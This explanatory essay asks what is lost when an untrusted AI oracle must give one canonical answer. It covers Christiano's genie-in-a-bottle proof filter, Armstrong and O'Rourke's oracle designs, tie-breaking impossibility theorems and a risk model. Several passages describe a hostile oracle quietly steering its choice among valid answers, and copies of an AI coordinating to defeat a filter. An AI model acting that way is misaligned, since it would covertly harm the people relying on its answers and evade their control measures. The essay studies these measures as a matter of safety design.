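# What is lost when an AI must give the one canonical answer to an open-ended design or planning question

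## Why would anyone want an AI to give only one possible answer?

An *oracle*, in writing on AI safety, is an AI system that only answers questions. It cannot send emails, move money or run programs on other machines. The idea appeals to people who expect AI systems to become very capable before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy, because an oracle looks easier to control than an AI that acts in the world. But people act on what they read, so even a perfectly confined AI affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. One way to reduce that influence is to accept only a single answer to each question, so that the oracle can only give that answer or fail to. This loses nothing when the answer is a sum or a date, but it may lose a great deal when the answer is a design for a building or a timetable, where many answers would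 do and people care which one they get.

### A schedule that passes every test

A bakery sends one van to nine cafés every morning. Two open at six and need their bread first. The other seven open at eight, and the town is small enough that the van can reach them all in time in any order. The owner asks an oracle for a schedule and writes down the conditions it must meet: every café appears once, the two early ones come first, and the bread arrives before opening time. These conditions are the *specification*, and the owner, who chose them, is the *specification author*. A small program that the owner trusts, the *checker*, tests the schedule against the specification. Any schedule it accepts is a *valid answer*.

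The two early cafés can be ordered in 2 ways and the other seven in 5,040, so there are 10,080 valid schedules. Whoever draws up the schedule has *discretion*, the freedom to choose among them. A natural measure of discretion is log₂ N, the number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, needed to pick one of N valid answers. This is about 13.3 bits for the bakery and 0 for a question with only one valid answer.

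The valid schedules differ in ways that matter to the people who live with them. Some take the van past the school just as the children arrive. Each one delivers to some café last, when the bread is cold. The owner may well care about these things but never have thought to write them down. A *hidden quality* is anything that makes one valid answer better than another but is missing from the specification.

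Suppose a human dispatcher draws up the schedule, and his sister owns one of the cafés. He puts her rival last every day. The checker rightly accepts his schedule because it meets every condition, but the check doesn't show why he picked it over the 10,079 other correct ones. An honest colleague drawing lots could have handed in the same schedule. The owner can at least ask around about a dispatcher. With an AI whose aims nobody knows, and which may understand the town's affairs better than the owner does, the worry is that it could use its discretion for its own ends every day while every schedule passes.

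Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two remedies. Their "counterfactual oracle" changes the AI's incentive. The AI shuts down before anyone reads its answer, and it earns a reward only on the rare occasions when no person sees the answer and an automatic system grades it. This suits questions that events will later settle, such as the price of a share in three months. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". Such lists have to stay short. In one of their examples, the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. Splitting the answer between two oracles is safe only if someone can verify the first half before asking for the second. The bakery's schedule needs more than 13 bits, and a set of architect's drawings needs millions.

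A *canonical answer* gets around the limit on length. It is the one valid answer that a fixed rule picks out, such as "of all the valid schedules, take the one that comes first in alphabetical order". If the rule determines every character, the answer can be a million characters long and still leave the AI no discretion. The person asking needs to know only the rule. Finding the answer can still be hard, so the AI's help would be useful.

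### Christiano's genie

An early version of the idea appears in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 forum post by Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher. Christiano imagined a genie that hates humanity and is far cleverer than all human scientists together, kept in a bottle with a filter on the neck. The bottle's owner can free the genie or destroy it, and the genie cares about that more than anything else. Christiano asked how much useful work the owner could safely get out of the genie. His main example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the great open problems of mathematics.

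Christiano argued that a filter that passes any correct proof is too weak, because the genie would still decide which correct proof the owner reads. His filter instead gives the owner a single word, always after ten minutes: "yes" if the genie has supplied a proof that meets the stated conditions, and "no" if it has not. The owner asks for a proof one binary digit long, then two digits, and so on, putting each question to a new genie. Suppose the first "yes" comes at ten million digits. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and if there is none, with 1, then with 10, and so on to the end. The owner thus writes out a complete proof without reading a line from any genie. It is the shortest proof that the genies could find and, among those of that length, the alphabetically first. Christiano held that the genies had no influence over which proof this was.

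The procedure takes two questions for every digit, so he also sketched a much faster one that returns a random proof instead of the alphabetically first. If there are N proofs and the owner adds k random conditions, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, about N/2^k proofs survive. When k is close to log₂ N, only one or two are left. Once a single proof remains, the genie can hand it over whole, because the filter would stop anything else. A proof a trillion digits long would take about 80 questions, about 40 to find its length by repeated halving and about 40 more to find the right k the same way.

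Several readers did not see why the scheme was needed, since an ordinary proof checker already rejects false proofs. One commenter replied that it worked by "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness", and that false proofs had never been the worry. Removing the AI's choice protects people from a malicious selection among valid answers, but it does not make the typical valid answer a good one. Christiano remarked that if nearly every cancer cure that fits the conditions would also wipe out humanity, then a cure that nobody picked will probably do so too.

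Under this scheme, a genie cannot fake a "yes", because the filter has to see the proof, but it can withhold a proof it has found and accept the punishment, which makes the search end somewhere else. Christiano first answered that no genie would accept destruction for the sake of the others. Commenters objected that many copies of a very capable AI might reason alike and act as one, even with no contact between them, and that nobody could be sure of giving an AI the simple desires the argument required. Christiano added a note to the post conceding that he would need a proof of what a rational agent will do and that no one knew how to supply one, and a second note saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

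The proposal failed because it depended on the AI's incentives. The owner had to trust the genies whenever they failed to produce a shorter or earlier proof. One reader suggested that the AI should also prove that its proof was the shortest. Christiano thought that a hundred smart people might well prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof. If a checker could confirm that an answer is the canonical one, the AI's motives would matter far less. A hostile AI's only choice would be whether to give that answer or refuse.

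### Checking that an answer is the canonical one

The computer science paper *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies this requirement formally. It considers a question x with many valid answers, one of which, s(x), is canonical. A checker with modest computing power exchanges messages with an answerer that has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. An honest answerer must be able to get the checker to output s(x) with a probability of at least two thirds. Whatever a dishonest answerer does, the checker must output either s(x) or nothing, again with a probability of at least two thirds.

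Such a procedure exists, with a small fixed number of exchanges, for matching up two networks that differ only in the names of their nodes, a problem that can have many valid answers. No procedure with a fixed number of exchanges is likely to exist for the NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling tasks and whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. This holds whichever valid answer is declared canonical. If such a procedure did exist, a hierarchy of problem types that most theorists believe to be infinite would collapse to its third level. A longer conversation, in which the number of exchanges grows with the size of the question, does let the answerer prove that its answer comes first in alphabetical order, but the answerer may need enormous computing power.

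These results concern the hardest cases, and everyday ones are often easier. Claiming that an answer is unique means claiming that no second valid answer exists, and software now certifies many claims of that type. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The system accepts a solver's report that a problem has no solution, or that a solution is optimal, only if a verified checker approves a certificate for it. Two separately built checkers both approved 15,662 proofs from one kind of solver. People review only the specifications, and Philipp acknowledges that a wrong specification can pass review.

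Interest in this style of assurance has grown well beyond oracles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that aim for firm safety guarantees, especially for highly autonomous or general systems. In 2026, the share of AI output that is formally checked varies widely. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with code for the proof-checking language Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), though in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In software, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, while *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley,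 2026) cites a study that found verification "has not kept pace".

### Form and substance

How much is lost by requiring a unique answer depends on the question. Some questions have one provably unique answer. An honest oracle and a hostile one must both give 89 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,633, so the person asking loses nothing by refusing every other reply.

Even here there is a small gap, since 89 × 97 and 97 × 89 are both correct. The two differ only in how someone writes them down, and a rule such as "smaller number first" closes the gap at no cost to anybody. Converting every answer to a standard form in this way is *normalisation*. The bakery's schedule shows how far it reaches:

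Abbey Café 6:10, Corner Café 6:25  
Corner Café 6:25, Abbey Café 6:10

Both lines send the van on the same trip, so they differ only in form. Swapping the two times in the second line would send the van to Corner Café first. That would be a *difference of substance*, one that changes what happens when people use the answer. Sorting the entries by time removes the difference of form but not the difference of substance.

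Normalisation can be harder than this. Two computer programs can do the same thing even if they look completely different, and no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do. One way round this is to keep the answer hidden and let people ask only questions whose results depend on what the answer does, not on how it is written. For instance, the van driver's phone could show only the next stop, which would be the same however the oracle wrote the schedule.

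Most practical questions are even harder, because their valid answers differ in behaviour. Suppose a simple, trusted program in a self-driving car blocks every command that would break the rules on speed, distance or right of way. The car can still cross town in countless ways, some smooth and some alarming. If engineers tighten the rules until only one sequence of commands is left, the car may no longer be able to drive well. The same problem applies to the bakery with its 10,080 schedules, and to most requests for a design or a plan.

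An owner who insists on one answer to such questions needs a *tie-break*, a rule that chooses among valid answers on grounds unrelated to what the asker wants, such as alphabetical order. Alphabetical order prevents the dispatcher from acting on the grudge, but it also gives Zoe's Café cold bread every morning for no good reason. The owner could look for a fairer rule, but some ties provably have no neutral one. The owner could also add conditions until only one schedule meets them all, but that requires knowing every relevant preference in advance, and people often discover what they want only when they see the options.

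## Can a unique answer be forced without an arbitrary tie-break?

A town wants to build its first clinic. The town is a perfect square with a regular street grid, every quarter has the same number of residents, and the only vacant plots are at the four corners, so the map looks the same from all four sides. The council asks an oracle for the best plot and wants a rule that singles out one of the four without favouring any of them.

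No such rule exists, and the proof is short. Call a rule *neutral* if relabelling the problem relabels its answer in the same way. If a mapmaker swaps the words "north" and "south", a neutral rule that used to answer "north-east" must now answer "south-east", which is the same piece of land under a new name. Now turn the map by ninety degrees. Write P for the problem, t for the turn and f(P) for the rule's answer. Neutrality requires that

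f(tP) = t f(P).

The turned map is identical to the original, so tP = P, and therefore f(P) = t f(P). The chosen plot must therefore stay where it is when the map turns. But the turn moves each of the four plots to the next corner, so none of them can be the answer.

The argument works only if a symmetry moves every valid answer. A fifth vacant plot at the exact centre would stay in place when the map is turned, so a neutral rule could choose it. Bad drainage at one corner would also break the rotational symmetry, because the turned map would no longer match the original. A neutral rule could then choose the plot diagonally opposite the wet one, but only because no other dry plot has an equivalent position, since it is no better than the other two. A more capable oracle would not help with the original question, because nothing in it distinguishes one corner from another.

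Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version for rankings. If a symmetry of the data can move one tied competitor into another's place in even one possible case, no fixed rule can both treat all competitors alike and always produce a ranking without ties. Suppose three football teams are level on points at the top of a league. A beat B 1–0, B beat C 1–0, C beat A 1–0, and all three had identical scores against everyone else. Goal difference, goals scored and head-to-head records cannot separate them, and neither can any other statistic computed from the same results.

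Feys lists four ways to handle the tie. The council could accept it and keep all four plots on its list, choose one by name (such as the first alphabetically), draw lots, or bring in information from outside the original question. Wimbledon took the last approach when it decided to settle very long matches with a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set. Feys observes that the playoff is a separate contest, so it only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere.

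For a council that distrusts its oracle, some ways of forcing a unique answer are safer than others. The oracle has no discretion if ties are broken alphabetically or by lots that the council draws itself. If the oracle draws the lots, it regains all its discretion, because nobody can tell an honest draw from a rigged one. The same is true if the tie is broken using outside information that the oracle supplies.

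### Two voters, two options

Voting theorists have studied for decades whether a rule can treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and always name a single winner. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) proves that this can be impossible even with two voters and two options. Suppose Ann wants tea, Bob wants coffee, the office can afford only one urn, and the rule picks tea. If the two drinks are swapped on both ballots, Ann's vote is for coffee and Bob's is for tea. A rule that treats the options alike must now pick coffee. But each drink still has one vote, and a rule that treats the voters alike depends only on how many votes each drink gets, so it must still pick tea. Starting from coffee leads to the same contradiction.

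The economist Hervé Moulin found in the early 1980s exactly when a rule of the desired kind exists. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) states the result for n voters who each rank all m options. Such a rule exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, where the same divisor may be used more than once. For Ann and Bob, m is 2, which is a divisor of 2, so there is no rule. With three voters and two options, the only available divisor is 3, and no sum of 3s makes 2, so a rule exists, namely majority vote.

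Three voters and three options fail again, because 3 is a divisor of 3. The troublesome ballots are a famous set, the Condorcet cycle:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If we replace a with b, b with c and c with a, each ballot becomes one of the others, so the set of ballots stays the same even though every option moves, just as the corners did.

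If a fourth option, d, is added and all three voters rank it last, Moulin's condition guarantees that some rule is neutral, treats the voters alike and always names one winner, because 4 is not a sum of 3s. But the earlier replacement still turns the ballots into one another, and it leaves only d unchanged. No sensible group would use such a rule, because it has to pick d, which every voter likes least.

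A second condition of Moulin's excludes such results by also requiring *efficiency*, which means never choosing an option when everyone prefers some other one. A rule that meets all four requirements exists if and only if n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m. This is much harder to satisfy than the first condition. A committee of 101 people can meet it for any vote on up to 100 options, because 101 is prime. If one member resigns, 2 divides the remaining 100, so the committee needs a tie-break rule for any vote on two or more options, even though the members' wishes haven't changed.

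Weaker standards of fairness solve the problem only in some cases. Ozkes and Sanver propose requiring only that each option win under the same number of possible combinations of ballots. Ann and Bob, choosing between tea and coffee, have four combinations. A rule that serves tea when they agree and coffee when they differ meets this standard, since each drink wins twice, but it serves tea even when both want coffee. If the rule must serve the drink they agree on and treat Ann and Bob alike, both mixed combinations must have the same winner, so one drink wins three of the four. Ozkes and Sanver do find larger cases where their standard works. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) proves that no rule can meet a different standard, based on the Banzhaf index of voting power, for two, four or eight voters choosing between two options.

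The best available compromise is Xia's "most equitable" refinement, which exists for any method that treats all voters equally and all options equally but allows ties. The refined method always names one winner and departs from equal treatment only when the ballots make equal treatment impossible. A specification author could use this idea to minimise favouritism, but some can remain even in large elections. Xia shows that, under the ballot format of New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, no method can always name one winner and treat all voters and all options equally once the number of voters is large enough.

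### The same question in other words

Alphabetical order breaks every tie, but the answer it picks depends on what things are called and the order in which they are listed. The alphabetically first delivery schedule sends the bakery's van to Zoe's Café last, and the café could get its bread earlier by changing its name to Aaron's. The result also changes if the owner asks for a loading list instead of a delivery list, even though the specification permits the same 10,080 trips and the tie-break is still alphabetical order. The bread for the last stop goes into the van first, so the loading list is the delivery list backwards. The alphabetically first loading list therefore sends the van to Zoe's before any of the other late-opening cafés, and the café at the start of the alphabet gets the cold bread.

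Mathematical rules can have the same weakness, though they look less arbitrary. One popular rule is to pick the *analytic centre* of the range of acceptable points. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) explains that, when the boundaries of the range are straight, this is the point that maximises the product of its distances to all of them. The rule keeps the chosen point well away from every boundary, which seems sensible.

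Take a kiosk on a pier one kilometre long, and let x be its distance from the gate. The conditions are x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1. Maximising the product of the two distances is the same as maximising

log x + log(1 − x).

The slope of this expression is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1/2. The kiosk goes in the middle.

Now suppose that the fire code and the planning code both say that the kiosk must not stand outside the gate, and a clerk copies both into the specification. The condition x ≥ 0 appears twice, and the expression becomes

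2 log x + log(1 − x).

Its slope is zero where 2/x = 1/(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The kiosk has moved 167 metres down the pier, although the acceptable spots are the same as before. With k copies of the condition, the centre lies at k/(k + 1), so anyone allowed to add harmless-looking copies can move the kiosk as close to the far end as they like.

*When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (2026) uses analytic centres to choose among possible directions, and notes that writing the conditions differently can change the centre, though repeating every condition equally often does not. Deleting exact duplicates only partly fixes this. On a one-kilometre pier, the condition x ≤ 2 duplicates no other condition and rules nothing out, but adding it to the original pair moves the centre from 0.5 to about 0.42. The checker would have to find and remove every condition that the others already imply, which is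 easy on the pier.

Even then, the centre depends on what the author decides to measure. Suppose a van must cover 60 kilometres in one to three hours. The midpoint is two hours, or 30 kilometres an hour. If the same limits are written as speeds, they run from 20 to 60 kilometres an hour. The midpoint is then 40, and the trip takes an hour and a half. Normalisation can standardise the wording of a specification, but somebody still has to decide whether time or speed is the natural quantity to average.

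### Principles that disagree

A specification author could avoid arbitrary tie-breaks by adopting a principle that people would accept on its merits. Economists who study bargaining have several such principles, and each can narrow infinitely many acceptable answers to one.

Suppose two farmers want to share a well. Let u be the first farmer's gain from an agreement and v the second's, each on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 is the most that farmer could get. The best agreements lie on the curve v = 1 − u², so more for one means less for the other. The curve is not symmetrical between the farmers, so the proof about the square town does not apply. The farmers ask an oracle for the fair agreement.

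| Principle | First farmer's gain | Second farmer's gain | What the principle assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.500 | 0.750 | A unit of gain counts the same for both |
| Nash solution | 0.577 | 0.667 | Units of gain do not matter, and neither do rejected agreements that drop out |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.618 | 0.618 | Each farmer should get the same share of the most he could have had |

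The sum of the two gains, u + 1 − u², is largest at u = 1/2, where its slope, 1 − 2u, is zero. Maximising the sum requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's. If someone measures the first farmer's gain in units half as large, the sum becomes 2u + 1 − u², which is largest at u = 1. The first farmer then gets everything and the second gets nothing, only because the units changed.

The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two gains instead. The product is u(1 − u²), and it is largest where its slope, 1 − 3u², is zero, at u = 1/√3, or about 0.577. Doubling the first farmer's numbers doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest one. Nash also assumed that the right agreement remains right when other agreements are ruled out.

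Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected that last assumption. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Here both maximums are 1, so the solution is where u = 1 − u², at about 0.618. Now suppose the first farmer's pump can't give him a gain above 0.7. Nash's solution stays at 0.577, since that agreement is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's falls to about 0.515 because the first farmer's maximum gain is smaller. A better pump would therefore strengthen his claim under their principle but not under Nash's. Reasonable people disagree about which principle is fair, and they can't settle it with mathematics.

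Each principle gives the well a unique answer that doesn't depend on alphabetical order. But moving from the largest sum to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises the first farmer's gain by 24% and cuts the second's by 18%. Whoever writes the principle into the specification chooses between these outcomes before the oracle starts work. A principle also doesn't always give a unique answer. If the curve were the straight line v = 1 − u, every agreement would have a sum of 1, and the largest-sum principle would leave them all tied.

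### Ties that are almost exact

In a real town, unlike a perfectly square one, one corner will have a few more elderly residents or a slightly faster road. A rule such as "choose the plot with the shortest average journey" will then select one plot without a tie-break. Exact ties become rare when there is a lot of data. If voters each toss a coin to decide between two options, 100 voters will split evenly about 8% of the time, and a million voters less than 0.1% of the time.

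Votes are a favourable case, though, because people can count them and agree in advance that a majority of one is enough. The clinic's numbers are estimates. Suppose the average journey is 11.304 minutes to the north-east plot and 11.306 to the south-west one, and the traffic survey is accurate to about half a minute. The rule picks the north-east plot. A second survey on a rainier day might favour the south-west plot, and nobody could say that either survey was wrong. The answer is unique, but it depends on a difference too small for the survey to measure. Energy planners often face this problem because their models produce many plans of nearly equal cost.

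Such digits also make the answer harder to check. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. Two programs that add the same journey times in different orders could therefore choose different plots and reject each other's answers, so the specification must also fix the order of the arithmetic. If the oracle helped estimate the journey times, it could change the result with an adjustment far too small for anyone to notice.

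Rounding the numbers to a precision that people can defend, such as the nearest minute, brings back the tie between the two plots. Treating plots as tied whenever they are within half a minute of each other can make the ranking inconsistent. With averages of 11.0, 11.4 and 11.8 minutes, the first plot ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third.

People also create some exact ties deliberately. A hospital may employ two nurses at the same grade, on the same hours and with the same length of service, because it wants to treat them the same. If one of them has to work on Christmas Day, the hospital's records give no basis for choosing between them, and more precise records would not help.

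### When a tie-break does no harm

Not every arbitrary selection is a loss. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing" distinguishes *choosing*, which is taking an option because you prefer it to the others, from *picking*, which is taking one when your preferences are perfectly balanced but you have to take something. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of sweets that all look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You can justify taking a sweet, but not taking that particular one. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* also holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that under the right circumstances each is as desirable as the other.

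A tie-break does no harm when it only replaces picking. If the bakery has two identical vans, the owner loses nothing by always sending the one with the lower number plate. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, argues that even governments should sometimes pick, since it is easier and simpler than choosing. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the stakes can be high, since picking requires only that preferences be balanced.

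In her wording, the sweets are identical as far as *you* can tell, which matters if the oracle is untrusted. If one of them is poisoned and the oracle knows which, a hostile oracle would exploit your indifference. A fixed rule such as "take the sweet nearest the rim" is then much better than letting the oracle pick, provided that the oracle did not fill the bowl.

Everyone the decision affects must also be indifferent between the options. The council may not mind which of the four corners is chosen, but the people living at each corner do, and both nurses care who works at Christmas. A lottery at least gives each person the same chance, whereas alphabetical order would send the same nurse to work every year.

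In many other decisions, a person finds neither option better but still isn't indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, describes a test that separates these cases from true ties. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier than the other. Then whipped cream is added to the pie, making it definitely tastier than before. If the two desserts had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now have to be tastier than the sorbet. But you may well find that it isn't, in which case the sorbet and the original pie were not equally tasty, even though neither was tastier.

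Chang says that such options are *on a par*. On her account, equally good options have zero difference in value, while options on a par have a real difference that favours neither, usually because they are good in very different ways. She places many of life's hardest decisions in this class, including which career to choose and where to live.

Philosophers dispute this. Joseph Raz held that some options cannot be compared, and others regard the cases as vague. *Parity and Comparability* raises a concern about Chang's "chaining argument", which is meant to show that the options are comparable at all. For a specification author, the dispute matters less than the test of whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. If it would, an arbitrary tie-break loses nothing. Otherwise, the options differ in a way the asker cares about, and the tie-break settles that difference without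 regard to the asker's priorities.

Repeated use makes this worse. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, points out that someone can make a series of permissible choices between options on a par and end up worse off than at the start. Suppose the council has a plan called "Station Road with parking", and regards a site at Mill Lane as on a par with Station Road, with or without parking. Alphabetical order selects Mill Lane. A year later, the council compares Mill Lane with "Basic Station Road", the original plan without the parking, and alphabetical order selects Basic Station Road. The council has lost the car park and gained nothing in return, though neither decision was a mistake on its own.

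This cannot happen with equally good options, because any exchange leaves you with something as good as you had before. For options on a par, Chang argues that earlier choices limit later ones. If the council has chosen Mill Lane over Station Road with parking, it should not then give up Mill Lane for Station Road without parking. An oracle that answers each question with no record of the previous ones cannot respect that limit. The council could avoid ending up with the worse version of Station Road by comparing all three plans at once, or by fixing a single ranking in advance that always places a better version of a plan above a worse one.

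That would stop the council from losing the car park, but alphabetical order or something like it would still decide between Station Road and Mill Lane. Suppose the Station Road site is beside the railway station, handy for people from the surrounding villages, and the Mill Lane site is on a quiet lane where the town's older residents live. The council finds neither site better, and a small improvement to one of them wouldn't change that. Chang believes that choices of this kind allow rational people to care about different things and so to differ from one another. Choosing a site would mean deciding whom the clinic is mainly for, and the tie-break would make that decision depend on the spelling of two street names.

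## How much worse is an answer picked by an arbitrary rule?

Choosing between Station Road and Mill Lane by spelling could still give the town the site it would prefer. The tie-break ignores quality, so over many questions it should do about as well as picking a valid answer at random. The asker loses the difference in quality between a random valid answer and the best one, which a well-meaning expert might have found. In return, the asker avoids the harm a hostile answerer could have done if free to choose among valid answers. A simple model can compare this loss with the harm avoided.

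### The best and the worst of many

Suppose the bakery's owner could score the hidden quality of every valid schedule in pounds a day, and the scores followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. About two thirds of the schedules would then score within σ of the average, and about one in 44 would score more than 2σ above it.

Suppose N valid answers have independent scores drawn from this curve. A rule unrelated to quality gets an average answer. A well-meaning answerer who can see the scores picks the best, and a hostile one picks the worst. If Φ(x) is the chance that a single answer scores less than x standard deviations above the average, the chance that all N do so is Φ(x)^N. A computer can work out the expected best score from that.

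| Valid answers | Discretion in bits | Expected best, above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24σ |
| 10,080 (the bakery) | 13.3 | 3.85σ |

The curve is symmetrical, so the expected worst answer is as far below the average as the expected best is above it. If σ is £10 a day, a dispatcher who could see every score would pick an answer worth, on average, nearly £39 a day more to the bakery than one picked by alphabetical order.

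The first few options matter most. Having ten answers to choose from instead of one is worth 1.54σ, and the next 990 add only another 1.70σ. A short proof shows why the gain grows so slowly. Measure all scores from the average and let M be the best of them. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of e^(tX) over all N scores X, because M is one of those scores. For a normal distribution, e^(tX) has an average of e^(t²σ²/2), so the sum has an average of N times that. Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, taking logarithms gives

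average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). With b bits of discretion, that is about 1.18σ√b, so quadrupling the bits doubles this upper bound on what a well-meaning answerer can add.

Alphabetical order gives the bakery the same schedule every day, and there is about a 16% chance that this schedule is more than σ worse than average. If the owner picked a new schedule at random each day, the good and bad days would even out.

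### When to let the AI choose

Let p be the probability that the answerer is hostile, g the expected gain from a well-meaning choice, and D the damage from a hostile one, both measured from the average answer. Letting the AI choose is better on average when

(1 − p)g > pD,

which means that D must be less than g(1 − p)/p. With 100 valid answers and a 1% chance of hostility, the limit is 99 × 2.51σ, or about 248σ.

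| Chance of hostility | Largest tolerable damage, 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14σ | 23σ | 29σ |
| 1% | 152σ | 248σ | 321σ |
| 0.1% | 1,537σ | 2,505σ | 3,238σ |

The tolerable damage depends much more on the chance of hostility than on the number of answers. Cutting that chance from 1% to 0.1% makes the tolerable damage ten times as large, while going from 10 answers to 1,000 only about doubles it.

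If a hostile AI could do nothing worse than pick the bottom of the bell curve, D would equal g, and the owner should let the AI choose whenever p < 1/2, meaning the AI is more likely than not to be well-meaning. The argument for a canonical answer therefore depends on damage far outside the ordinary range of quality. At the bakery, this could be a schedule that leaves the van outside a thief's door with the week's takings inside. If that costs £2,000, or 200σ, the owner should let the AI choose only if the chance of hostility is below about 1.9%. A long run of good schedules would be weak evidence that the chance is that low, because a hostile AI could pick good ones until the takings were worth stealing.

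So far, the well-meaning answerer has seen hidden quality exactly. Suppose instead that it sees only an estimate, which has correlation ρ with the true quality. An answer whose estimate is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρzσ above average, so picking the highest of 100 estimates gains 2.51ρσ instead of 2.51σ. If the estimate is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread, ρ is about 0.71 and the gain is 1.77σ. If ρ is only 0.1, the gain is 0.25σ, and the tolerable damage at a 1% chance of hostility falls from 248σ to about 25σ.

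When ρ is zero, the owner takes the risk without gaining anything. ρ can also be negative. A dispatcher who wrongly believes that the shortest route is always the best may keep sending the van past the school, and do worse than if he had chosen routes alphabetically.

A hostile answerer may not need to judge quality so well. It can rob the van without knowing whether the cafés mind cold bread. Poor information about what the owner wants can therefore shrink the gain without reducing the damage a hostile answerer can do.

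### Damage without a limit

If D has no upper limit, no chance of hostility is small enough to satisfy the inequality. That seems to settle the matter in favour of the canonical answer, but an arbitrary rule can also land on a disaster by accident. Suppose that a fraction q of valid answers is disastrous. A well-meaning answerer recognises these and avoids them, and a hostile one picks a disastrous answer whenever there is one. The arbitrary rule then leads to disaster with probability q, and free choice does so with probability

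p × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

If a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh everything else, only these two probabilities matter.

Let q be one in 10,000 and p be 1%. The chance that at least one of the bakery's 10,080 schedules is disastrous is then 64%, so free choice leads to disaster more than 60 times as often as alphabetical order. With 100 valid answers, the two are almost equally dangerous. With ten, free choice leads to disaster only a tenth as often, because a hostile AI will rarely find a disastrous answer among them and a well-meaning one will avoid any that is there. As long as disasters are rare, free choice is safer when p is less than roughly 1/N.

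One compromise is for the owner to pick ten valid schedules at random and let the AI choose among them. The AI would have 3.3 bits of discretion instead of 13.3, but a well-meaning one could still deliver 40% of the full gain. In this example, the compromise is both better and safer than alphabetical order. It works only if the owner can pick valid answers at random without the AI's help, which is easy for a delivery schedule but very hard for a set of architect's drawings.

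The case for letting the AI choose freely is stronger when the specification is loose. Suppose that one in 20 of the drugs that pass a list of tests would kill the patient, much as in Christiano's example of the cancer cures. If many drugs pass, an arbitrary rule picks a lethal one 5% of the time, while an AI with a 1% chance of being hostile picks one 1% of the time. The canonical answer is safer only when a random valid answer is less likely to be disastrous than the answer the AI would choose.

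### Rules that do worse than chance

All of this assumes that the order the rule follows is unrelated to quality. If the two are related, the rule can do far worse than average.

Suppose a county has 100 possible sites for phone masts, and masts on adjoining sites would interfere with each other. The rule is to go down a list of the sites and pick each one that doesn't adjoin a site already picked. One site, the hub, is a large field that adjoins all 99 others, and none of those adjoin each other. If the hub is first on the list, it is the only site picked, so the county gets one mast when it could have had 99. If any other site is first, the hub is excluded and the county gets 99 masts.

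If the sites are listed in random order, the hub comes first one time in 100, and the county gets about 98 masts on average. But people seldom write lists in random order. A surveyor may number the sites from the centre outwards or start with the largest, and either method puts the hub first. If the list is alphabetical, somebody who wanted the plan to fail could put the hub first just by renaming it.

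If the specification also requires that there be no room for another mast, the only two valid plans are the hub alone and the other 99 sites. An AI allowed to choose between them would have one bit of discretion, but its choice would change the number of masts by 98. Counting bits measures how much freedom an answerer has, but not how much harm or good it can do with that freedom.

The county could avoid the problem by asking for as many masts as possible and using the list only to break ties. On this map, that leaves one plan. But on a large and tangled map, finding the largest plan, or confirming that no larger one exists, can be as hard as the NP-complete problems.

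The loss is so large because the rule applies at every step, and each choice limits the ones that follow. A tie-break used only at the end, to choose among finished plans of equal merit, can't cause this kind of loss.

### Lotteries for school places

Researchers can measure this effect in school admissions. Many pupils want the same schools, and a school often has no reason to prefer one applicant to another. In Boston, for example, priority depends on where children live and where their siblings go to school, so large groups of children tie. New York and Boston assign places using *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that requires every school to rank its applicants without ties, so they break ties by lottery.

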